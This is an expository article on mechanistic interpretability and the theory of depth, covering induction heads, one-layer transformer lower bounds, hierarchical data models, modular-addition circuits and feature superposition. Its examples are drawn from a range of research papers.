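One network counts. With s = x₁ + … + x₈, it has eight hidden units in a single layer, ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1) and so on up to ReLU(s − 7), and its output is

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2ReLU(s − 7).

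As s goes up from 0 to 8, this output alternates between 0 and 1, as parity should.

The other network is a tree of XORs. Two units compute the XOR of bits a and b as ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1). The first hidden layer handles four pairs of bits, the next combines the four results into two, and the last combines those into one. The tree has 14 units in three hidden layers, which makes it the larger network here.

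The two networks agree on all 256 inputs, so testing their outputs on these inputs can't tell them apart. In the tree, the partial parity x₁ XOR x₂ is a weighted sum of two units in the first hidden layer, so a linear probe can read it without error, and flipping it also flips the final answer. In the counting network, every hidden activation depends only on s, so the inputs 11000000 and 10100000 produce identical activations, although x₁ XOR x₂ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The best possible probe of these activations, linear or not, would be right on only 146 of the 256 inputs, or 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

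A better tool would not help, because the feature isn't there. The tree also lacks some features, such as x₂ XOR x₃, because it pairs the bits differently. A probe can read the count s from the tree's first hidden layer, because the four units of the form ReLU(a + b) add up to s. But the next layer receives only the four partial parities, so inputs with different counts and the same partial parities have identical activations from that layer on.

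Adding two units to the counting network would make the feature x₁ XOR x₂ readable, but the network would have no layer left to combine it with x₃ XOR x₄.

Training might not produce either of these networks, because gradient descent has great difficulty with parity in general. One reason is that, if all bit strings are equally likely, knowing x₁ XOR x₂ leaves the full parity at exactly 50:50. Computing this feature in a lower layer of the tree therefore wouldn't reduce the loss until the layers above were already using it correctly.

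### Learning a hierarchy

Training is easier when each intermediate feature helps predict the label. The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates artificial data of this kind. It replaces a label with a string of s symbols, choosing at random among m rules for that label. It then replaces each symbol with s symbols from the next level, again choosing among m rules, and continues for L levels. The learner is given only the label and the final string, which has length sᴸ. In the version relevant here, no two symbols can produce the same string, so the label is always recoverable. Different strings from the same symbol are called synonyms.

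Cagnetta's group conjectured, from experiments and rough calculations, that a deep network needs on the order of mᴸ examples and a shallow one on the order of m^(sᴸ), where m is the number of rules per symbol, s is the number of symbols per rule and L is the number of levels. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 64 examples against 65,536, ignoring constant factors. Ren, Dandi and colleagues proved the claim about deep networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), but the claim about shallow networks is still a conjecture.

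The proof shows how a network can learn hidden symbols that nobody labelled. Suppose three of label X's four rules begin with the symbol A, but only one of label Y's four does, and A can turn into "fg" or "hk". A string that starts with either pair then has label X with probability ¾, because the label affects the opening letters only through A. A layer trained to predict the label from the opening letters will therefore give "fg" and "hk" the same output. Other symbols will usually have other probabilities, so this output can represent A, and the next layer up can treat it as a symbol and repeat the process.

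Unlike ordinary back-propagation, Ren and colleagues' procedure trains one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer learns to predict the label directly from the first group of symbols at its level. A fixed random transformation sits between the trained layers. Each stage is therefore a single-layer learner on fixed features. Such a learner could not form intermediate concepts by itself, but a stack of them can, because each one's output becomes the next one's input.

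The designers also help the network a lot: they know how many symbols each rule produces and build an architecture whose groups match the hidden tree. They assume that symbols which are not synonyms differ enough in their label probabilities, and they verify this for suitably random rules. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find such features under these conditions. It does not cover networks whose layers all train at once, or data whose hierarchy the designers have to guess.

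### Grammars in transformers

Sentences have a related kind of hierarchy, in which words form phrases and phrases form clauses. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that can handle simplified grammars with a fixed number d of levels. Given the start of a sentence, the transformer puts almost all its probability on words that the grammar allows next.

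The transformer works upwards from the words. At each level, attention heads collect the symbols that belong together, and an MLP looks up which rule they match and writes the parent symbol into a new coordinate of the residual stream. The lower-level symbols remain in their own coordinates, so a linear probe can separate the symbols. The d transformer layers are followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers that compute the possible next words, each with at most 4cBM² units. Here M is the largest number of rules at any level, B is the largest number of symbols in a rule, and c is the number of different tree shapes the grammar allows. A finite-state machine for the same grammar would have to track every combination of unfinished phrases, so the number of states it needs grows exponentially with d.

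The construction is an existence proof and involves no training. Its attention heads attend to fixed positions and ignore the content of the words. Its dependence on c makes it impractical for real text, where sentences have many shapes, and excludes grammars in which a phrase can contain phrases of its own type without limit.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers with 12 layers and 768 dimensions from scratch on artificial grammars, in experiments that Nandakumar and colleagues describe. The grammars allowed more than 10⁸⁰ possible strings, with sequences of up to 729 tokens, and the models generated valid strings almost perfectly. Training also produced readable representations of the hidden grammatical symbols, which linear probes recovered from the residual stream in the final layers. Some attention heads had learned to attend to the boundaries of phrases. The probes alone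 do not establish that the models used the symbols to choose the next token, but the attention patterns make it plausible.

Trained models may differ in design from the theoretical one. Nandakumar and colleagues reserve separate coordinates for separate grammatical states, whereas trained networks seem to pack features into overlapping directions. The researchers note that it is an open question how ordinary training leads to such a compressed version of a grammar.

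## What can a one-layer transformer do, and what needs a second layer?

A transformer with no layers can still predict the next token. An embedding matrix W_E turns the current token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix W_U turns that vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Nothing moves information between positions, so the prediction depends only on the current token. Such a model can at best store a table of bigrams, which are pairs of tokens that tend to occur side by side, such as "Barack Obama".

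In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added one attention layer to this model, and then a second. They left out the MLPs, which they had had little success in understanding, so anything their models could do beyond bigrams came from attention.

### Two tables per head

In a one-layer model, every attention head reads the original token vectors, since no earlier layer has changed them. Suppose the current token is b and some earlier token is a. Two products of weight matrices determine what the head does with a. The query-key circuit, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, and the entry for b and a sets how strongly the head attends from b to a. The output-value circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, is a second table, whose entry for a and c is the amount by which full attention to a raises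 the logit of c. The logit of c as the next token is the bigram entry for b and c plus, for every head and every position up to the current one,

(attention from b to a) × (output-value entry for a and c).

A head therefore works on triples of the form "a … b c", which Elhage's group named skip-trigrams. One head raised the logit of "nes", the next part of "Knesset", when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K". Most heads mainly copied earlier text. If " Ralph" has appeared as a single token and the current token is the fragment "R", such a head can attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

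If a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. She can look up any entry of either table without running the model, though each output-value table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

The tables explain some odd mistakes. After "keep", a head may usefully boost both "in mind" and "at bay". Let q(in) and q(at) be the attention to "keep" from the two current tokens, and let v(mind) and v(bay) be the two output-value entries. The correct phrases get boosts of q(in)v(mind) and q(at)v(bay), and the wrong ones get q(in)v(bay) and q(at)v(mind). Multiplying the two boosts in either pair gives the same product, so the head cannot boost both correct phrases more than both wrong ones. It must also boost "keep in bay" or "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights.

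### Tokens compete for attention

Someone who reads a list of skip-trigrams one entry at a time will miss that the effect of a token such as "keep" depends on what else is in the text. A head's attention weights add up to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others.

Suppose a one-layer transformer reads two bits as tokens, followed by a fixed "=" token, and must output their XOR at the end. Fixed skip-trigrams can't do this because, like a perceptron, they only add up a contribution from each bit. Two attention heads can do it if a 1 has a value of one and a 0 has a value of zero. One head gives 0s an enormous attention score, so its output is close to 1 only if both bits are 1, which is AND. The other gives 1s an enormous score, so its output is close to 1 if either bit is 1, which is OR. Subtracting AND from OR gives XOR. It is less clear how much such interactions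 matter in one-layer models trained on ordinary text.

Viswanathan proved that a single head with a linear readout cannot compute XOR. Whatever the head's dimension, its outputs for 01 and 10 lie on the line segment between its outputs for 00 and 11, so no plane can separate the two pairs. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) describes and extends this work. It shows that to compute the parity of n bits, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial that reads their output must be at least n. A linear readout has degree 1, so it needs at least n heads. The proof of this bound builds on Minsky and Papert's result about the order of parity.

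Their other example is a list of numbers from which a linear readout must recover both the smallest and the largest. One head can easily support either task, but to support both it needs exponentially more dimensions or precision than two heads do. Roughly, if the head attends more to larger numbers, the smallest number has little effect on the average, and the largest has little effect if the head attends more to smaller ones. A linear probe is a linear readout, so these results also limit what a probe can recover from one head.

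A single attention head cannot do some tasks, however wide it is. Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026) studied one such task, endpoint selection, in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*. The model receives an arrow from u to v in a directed graph, then a selector, 1 or 2, and then a fixed marker token. At the marker, it must output u if the selector is 1 and v if the selector is 2.

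The model fails if the graph's arrows form a cycle. Before the head divides by its total attention weight, each candidate's score is a sum of separate terms for u, v, the selector and the marker. The division doesn't change the ranking of the candidates. Let s(x) be how much more selector 1 favours candidate x than selector 2 does. For an arrow from u to v, u must score higher than v under selector 1 and lower than v under selector 2. The terms for u and v are the same in both cases, so this requires s(u) > s(v). If the arrows go from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a, the model needs s(a) > s(b) > s(c) > s(a), which is impossible.

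If a graph has no cycles, we can order its points so that every arrow runs forward. One head then makes no errors if s decreases along that order. Two heads can handle any graph. The first copies u unless selector 2 is present, in which case it attends almost entirely to selector 2 and writes nothing. The second does the same with v and selector 1. *Two (narrow) heads are better than (an arbitrarily wide) one* reports experiments in which training reliably found one-head solutions for graphs without cycles and two-head solutions for all graphs.

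Hsu and Xu point out that the limit disappears if the model may answer at the selector's position, because the query can then depend on the selector and direct the head to u or v. They also note that a single head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function, given enough dimensions or precision. A second head is useful mainly because the model then doesn't need as many dimensions or as much precision.

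### An induction head, step by step

A head in the second layer reads vectors that already include the first layer's output. Its query, key or value can therefore depend on what an earlier head wrote, and Elhage et al. call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. In V-composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the two together act like one extra head. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, in a way that no single head can reproduce.

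If the second layer of an attention-only transformer doesn't use the first layer's output, it adds nothing that extra heads in the first layer couldn't. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains this for tiny models that have an eight-dimensional residual stream and have to complete a sentence with the right name. Without composition between the layers, two layers of one head each are equivalent to one layer of two heads, with each head writing to its own four dimensions.

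The small two-layer models that Elhage's group trained used composition mainly for one purpose, to build induction heads. Take the text "Vera Kovac phoned Vera" and suppose that each word is one token. A model that has never met Vera Kovac should still guess that "Kovac" comes next. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there:

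| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | nothing useful |
| 2 | Kovac | "the token before me was Vera" |
| 3 | phoned | "the token before me was Kovac" |
| 4 | Vera | "the token before me was phoned" |

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "Vera", and its keys from the added information in the right-hand column. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there. The value vector at that position carries the token "Kovac". The head's output-value circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, so here it raises the logit of "Kovac".

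The intermediate feature "the previous token was Vera" makes this possible. In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 can depend only on the word "Kovac" and its position, so the head's attention to that position can't depend on whether "Vera" came just before it. A one-layer model could write the feature into the residual stream at position 2, but it has no later head to use it.

Because the second layer only checks whether two tokens are the same, the method works for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested their model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Attention patterns alone show that the second head attends to "Kovac", but not that it depends on the previous-token head to find it.

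The researchers later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of head composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link from the previous-token head. But two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in a model this small, the circuit is somewhat more complicated than the textbook version.

### Do larger models rely on it?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and raise the logit of the token it attends to. They proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this by comparing the loss at the 500th token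 with the loss at the 50th.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, models with more than one layer changed abruptly, which showed as a bump in the loss curve. During this change, induction heads formed and most of the in-context learning appeared. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues regard their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models. For large models with MLPs, their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational, and something else that develops at the same time could be responsible.

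Induction heads seem to take longer to form when the text is longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal version of the task with a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. Within those three dimensions, the time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as much training.

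### Why one layer needs so much room

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that, to manage without the intermediate feature, a one-layer transformer would have to grow in proportion to the length of the text. The proof uses a problem from communication theory called INDEX. Alice has k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice, who does not know i, sends Bob one message, and Bob must then state the bit fᵢ.

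Alice has to send at least k bits. With a shorter message, there are fewer possible messages than bit strings, so two different strings must lead to the same message. If i is a place where those strings differ, Bob will be wrong about one of them.

The next step is to turn the problem into an induction task. Alice and Bob write a string of the form

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

in which Bob fills in the e's, with "?" at place i and 0 everywhere else. If Alice's bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 3, the string is

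0 1 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The earlier "?" stands just before f₃, so a model that performs induction at the final "?" must output f₃, which is 0.

Now suppose a one-layer transformer can do this. At the final position, each head computes a weighted average of value vectors. The weight and value at any earlier position depend only on that position, the token there and the final "?". Alice can therefore add up the terms for her own tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her value vectors, which is a list of m numbers, and the logarithm of her total weight. If the model works with p bits of precision, each number takes at most a constant multiple of p bits. Bob completes the average with his own terms, runs the rest of the model and reads off fᵢ.

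With h heads, Alice's message has C·h·m·p bits for some constant C. It needs at least k bits, and the string has length n = 2k + 1, so

h × m × p ≥ (n − 1) / (2C).

This bound holds however wide the MLP after the attention layer is, because Bob may apply any function to the completed sum at the final position. The limit is how much information one attention layer can bring to that position.

The same proof would not work for two layers. After the first layer, the vector at f₃ may record that a "?" came just before it, so Alice can no longer compute her part of the sum without knowing Bob's number. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and precision that grows only as the logarithm of n, provided the alphabet has at most n symbols.

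The theorem describes how model size must grow with input length, and at ordinary lengths it rules out less than its title suggests. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product h × m × p of about 147,000, so the bound alone would not prevent it from handling strings of a few thousand bits. It would presumably have to pack most of the string into the final vector and decode it with a very large MLP. This may be computable, but it seems hard to learn through training. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Alberto Bietti and others in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on an induction task and two-layer ones were not.

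### Searching a graph

The previous-token feature also appears in a task that looks more like reasoning. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, consider a transformer that receives a list of arrows in a directed graph, a target and a starting point, and must find a route by depth-first search. From the current point, the search follows an arrow to a point it has not visited. If there is none, it goes back a step. The model writes out each point as it goes, so every step is one forward pass.

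Before it can do any of this, the model must be able to take a point q with exactly one outgoing arrow and name the point at the other end. Ma and Sojoudi adapt the INDEX proof to this lookup. Alice's bits determine where the arrows end, and Bob makes one of the arrows start at q. A one-layer transformer can therefore do the lookup only if heads × dimension × precision grows at least in proportion to the number of arrows, which can be on the order of N² in a graph with N points.

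Two layers can do the whole search with a product on the order of N log N. The first layer copies each token into the next position, so the vector at the end of an arrow also records where that arrow starts. The second layer can then use the current point to find the arrows that leave it. Exact search needs at least on the order of N bits, because the model must track which of the N points it has visited.

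The saving is only in how much information each attention layer must deliver to one position. Ma and Sojoudi claim no advantage in the number of weights or running time, since the weight matrices in their construction are also about N by N and a dense graph takes about N² tokens to write down.

Further layers allow the model to look ahead before it commits to a branch. With k layers, for k of at least 3, it can check whether the target is reachable within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. That comes to 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten, because each added layer doubles the distance covered. But looking further ahead does not guarantee a shorter search on every graph. (Many layers also have limits of their own, which depend on how much the model must do in one forward pass.)

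Ma and Sojoudi prove that an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent can train a two-layer transformer to search unseen graphs if the training examples are suitably chosen. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that the choice of examples also mattered in experiments on a related task, where small transformers learned to search when given the right training distribution.

### Layers that training may not use

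A two-layer transformer can still solve a task in one step. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two-layer models that learn to sort. With one head per layer, some models sorted in two stages, while others, trained from different random starting weights, used a single stage. The researchers could delete the second attention layer from the single-stage models without hurting performance. Only the two-stage models worked on long inputs.

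But this failure occurred only in models with one head per layer. Models with two layers and two heads per layer handled longer inputs whether or not they used the second layer. The architecture therefore doesn't determine whether a model uses a two-stage algorithm, and someone looking for one would have to examine the trained model.

On other tasks, trained models use three layers for different steps. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studied sequences in which each token depends on the token a fixed distance before it. The distance varies between sequences, so the model has to infer it. Trained three-layer models followed the researchers' hand-built solution: the first layer extracted the probability of each transition under each possible distance, the second combined this evidence over the sequence, and the third attended to the token at the chosen distance. The layers divided the work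 in the same way even when the second had only one to three heads for five possible distances. Using more than three layers brought no improvement.

### What an MLP adds to one layer

The skip-trigram models all lacked MLPs. An ordinary one-layer transformer has one, so it also has hidden units. The input to each hidden unit is a weighted sum over the current token and the tokens the heads attend to. The unit applies ReLU or a similar function to this sum, and its effect on the logits is the resulting activation multiplied by a fixed vector. Elhage and colleagues described how to work out the sum and the vector from the model's weights, but they found few units they could interpret.

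In 2023, Neel Nanda and four colleagues found unexpectedly rich features in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Given a and b, the model had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

The trained network placed the numbers on circles. For a small set of frequencies k, and with w = 2πk/113, its embedding represented a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention layer and MLP then combined the two inputs according to the identity

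cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

and the corresponding one for the sine. The output layer gave each candidate answer c a logit close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over these frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct remainder. A single frequency would separate the correct answer from its closest rival by only about 0.0015, since cos(2π/113) is about 0.9985. Other frequencies have different closest rivals, so adding them up widens the gap.

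Nanda's group also tested whether the network used these features. Removing the important frequencies destroyed its performance, while removing the rest did no harm. During training, the network first memorised its examples and only much later answered new ones correctly. Measurements of the frequencies showed that the circular features developed gradually before this sudden improvement.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and three colleagues showed that similar networks can learn another method. It adds the two points on the circle directly:

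cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2·cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2).

The sum contains information about a + b, but its size depends on a − b and is close to zero when the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle. The MLP has to compensate for this. A researcher who has seen only the first network might look for products of sines and cosines in the second and not find them in the expected form.

In "Towards Monosemanticity", also from 2023, Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer language model whose MLP had 512 hidden units. Many of these units responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, focusing on one with 4,096 dictionary entries, and found entries for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. No single hidden unit corresponded to Arabic script.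 When the researchers set an entry to a high value, the model produced text of the matching kind.

Features such as one for Arabic text are compatible with the lower bound for induction, because recognising Arabic doesn't require the model to look up a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. Many of the dictionary's entries stood for a particular token in a particular kind of context, such as "the" in mathematical writing. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to the middle of a full-size model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found more abstract entries, some of which responded to the same subject in several languages and in images. Depth may well have contributed to this, but the larger model also differed in width and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers.

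### Induction in one layer after all

Olsson and colleagues made a small change to the architecture that lets a single layer perform induction. They gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1 and replaced the key kⱼ at position j with a "smeared" key,

s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁.

The key at "Kovac" then contains part of the key of "Vera". A first-layer head can match it with the query at the second "Vera" and copy "Kovac", because the change doesn't affect the values. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they did without smeared keys. This is some of the best evidence that induction heads cause the improvement, because the researchers changed whether and when the heads could form, and in-context learning changed accordingly.

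The INDEX proof does not cover smeared keys, because the keys of Alice's tokens now depend on Bob's. Induction needs some way for information about one token to reach the key of the next. A first layer is the usual way, but smeared keys provide another. They also change where a researcher has to look for a feature. In an ordinary two-layer model, a probe of the residual stream at "Kovac" after the first layer can find the feature "the token before me was Vera". With smeared keys, that information may be present only in the key, so the same probe could miss it even though the model's prediction depends on it.

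## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

The dictionary in "Towards Monosemanticity" had eight times as many entries as the model's MLP had hidden units. If more than an eighth of those entries correspond to real features, the layer holds more features than it has dimensions. The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, which Barez and colleagues list separately. Either one could be true of a network without the other.

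The linear representation hypothesis is about form. It holds that each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ, and that a layer's activations are roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current strength of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The strength fᵢ can depend on the input in a complicated way, but the step from strengths to activations has to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) gives a practical reason to expect this linear form. Every unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so in one step it can pick out a feature stored along a direction.

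The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer has more features (n) than dimensions (d), so some feature directions must overlap. A layer with 50 features in 100 dimensions could represent them linearly without any superposition.

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is not enough to show superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two features stored on two separate units. Rotating this code by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the features' directions stay at right angles, so they don't interfere. They also describe work by Lecomte and others in which random starting weights put several features on the same unit even though each could have had its own.

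### Three features in a plane

The smallest case that is easy to draw has three features in two dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two, so the dot product of any two directions is cos 120°, or −½. To read a feature, a unit takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

| Active features | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
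|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its overlaps with the other two are negative and ReLU removes them, so the result is exact. When two are active, each active feature gives an output of ½, the same as a single feature at half strength. If features can only be on or off, a threshold of ¼ still identifies which are active. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

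Interference between features that share dimensions matters more when those features often occur together. Suppose there are three features, each active independently with probability p. Among inputs with at least one active feature, about 1% have more than one if p is 0.01, and 57% do if p is 0.5. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs.

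### How many directions fit?

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to each other, but many more can be nearly so. Two directions chosen at random have an overlap of typical size 1/√d, and the probability that it exceeds some tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). N random directions form about N²/2 pairs. Multiplying the two numbers shows that, as long as N is below

exp(dε²/4),

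some choice of N directions keeps every overlap below ε.

For a tolerance of 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192, because the number grows exponentially and doubling d squares it. The formula is useful only when d is large. In 1,000 dimensions it guarantees only 12 directions, although 1,000 fit there at exact right angles.

Small overlaps between pairs of features can still add up. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that for random directions, the interference in a reading is typically about √(k/d) when k features are active at once. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1 for 41 active features and about 0.5 for a thousand. The interference doesn't depend on n, the total number of features. Requiring one linear readout to work for every possible combination of k active features is stricter. Shi and colleagues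 report a recent result by Garg and others that the number of dimensions must then grow nearly as fast as k², but only logarithmically with n.

### The toy models

None of this shows that training would produce overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues tested that in 2022 with a very small network. It received n features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compressed them into d dimensions, and the network rebuilt them as

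x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training minimised the squared error, with a larger weight on more important features.

When the network had two dimensions for five features and every feature was always present, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

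The simplest version of the trade-off has one dimension and two features, each independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network keeps one feature and drops the other, it makes an error with probability p. It can instead store the difference h = f₁ − f₂ and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p² and makes both readings wrong. The expected number of errors is then 2p², so sharing the dimension is better when p is below ½. In the experiments, the trained networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature its own dimension.

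When Elhage's group trained larger versions with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features tended to form small separate groups. These included opposite pairs, pentagons, triangles like the one above, and tetrahedra, which fit four features into three dimensions. Features that often occurred together tended to be at right angles, and features that rarely did tended to point in opposite directions. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly specific to the toy model and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

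### Computing with overlapping features

The toy network only stores features and reads them back. A real layer also has to compute new ones, such as "wheel and window" from "wheel" and "window". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives m yes-or-no features, few of them active at once, and has to make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. If each pair had its own unit, 1,000 features would need 499,500 units.

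Their construction needs far fewer units. Each unit adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts one before applying ReLU, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are. Averaging all the units whose subsets contain both A and B estimates "A and B". Suppose there are ten such units. If only A and B are active, each unit outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are active, and just one of the ten subsets contains C, that unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. The average is then 0.1, which is close enough to 0 to count as "no".

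When each of the m input features has its own coordinate, the number of units needed grows only as a power of log m. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the single-layer theorem requires about √m units, up to logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3), the rate for deep networks.) Small errors would accumulate over many layers, so the deep version adds a layer after each round of ANDs to reduce the errors in the stored features. A network of width d can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

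Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. A probe could therefore find "wheel and window" in a layer even if training never produced that feature and no later layer uses it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bound. They required the network to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs and pass the results on in superposition. There are so many possible lists that it takes on the order of m′·log m′ bits to specify one, and the weights are the only place to put the specification. If the network has n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, it has on the order of n² weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, n must therefore be at least on the order of

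√(m′·log m′).

They also constructed a network that needs on the order of √m′·log m′ units, which is close to the lower bound. For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 4,500 units and the construction needs about 20,000. Only storing a million sparse features, without computing them, takes on the order of log m′ dimensions, or about 20. So n units can store exponentially many features but can compute at most on the order of n²/log n.

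Hänni's single layer doesn't break the lower bound, even though about √m units make roughly m²/2 ANDs readable. The layer always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to record which ones were chosen. Reading a particular AND also requires a separate readout, which the unit count leaves out. *Compressed Computation* (2025) similarly argues that the readout for this task makes the model effectively two layers deep.

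For deep networks, Adler and Shavit's construction gets nearly d² features from width d, compared with d^1.5 for Hänni's. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts Adler and Shavit's method, which applies a threshold after every stage, with that of Hänni's group, which passes on approximate values.

Li and colleagues have since worked out the constant factors for a related question. They count the dimensions of the stored vector and allow each AND its own readout unit. With random directions and k of m features active, reading all the ANDs takes between 2k·ln m and 16k·ln m dimensions when k is extremely small compared with m. The lower figure applies if every output must be right with high probability and the readout's threshold is optimal. The higher figure applies if the expected number of errors must approach zero and the threshold is halfway between one active feature and two.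 The first requirement is easier to meet because the ANDs share features, so errors tend to cluster on a few inputs. For 10 active features out of a million, the full formulas give about 1,370 and 2,580 dimensions.

It is less clear whether trained networks compute this way. One part of Adler and Shavit's construction routes each input to a small group of units reserved for a particular output. They report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained with ordinary gradient descent. There is little evidence from language models. The theory also assumes sparse yes-or-no features, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

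### Days on a circle

Some features don't fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) ran Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. At many layers, the activations for the days or months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto the two directions in which they varied most.

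A single direction can't represent this feature. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so telling those two apart takes both coordinates. A circle also suits the task, because adding two days means rotating by two sevenths of a turn, much as in the network that learned modular addition. When Engels and colleagues changed a day's position on the circle, the models' answers tended to change accordingly. GPT-2 also represented the days and months as circles but did very poorly on both tasks, so the circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

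Engels and colleagues also found that adding "early" or "late" shifted a day's position slightly towards the previous or next day, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main results come from Llama. They moved the activation at layer 2 around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect at layer 28. A step had a large effect between two days but very little near any of the seven days.

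They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days. Clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. With a prompt like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the circle barely changed the predicted hour, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary web text clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

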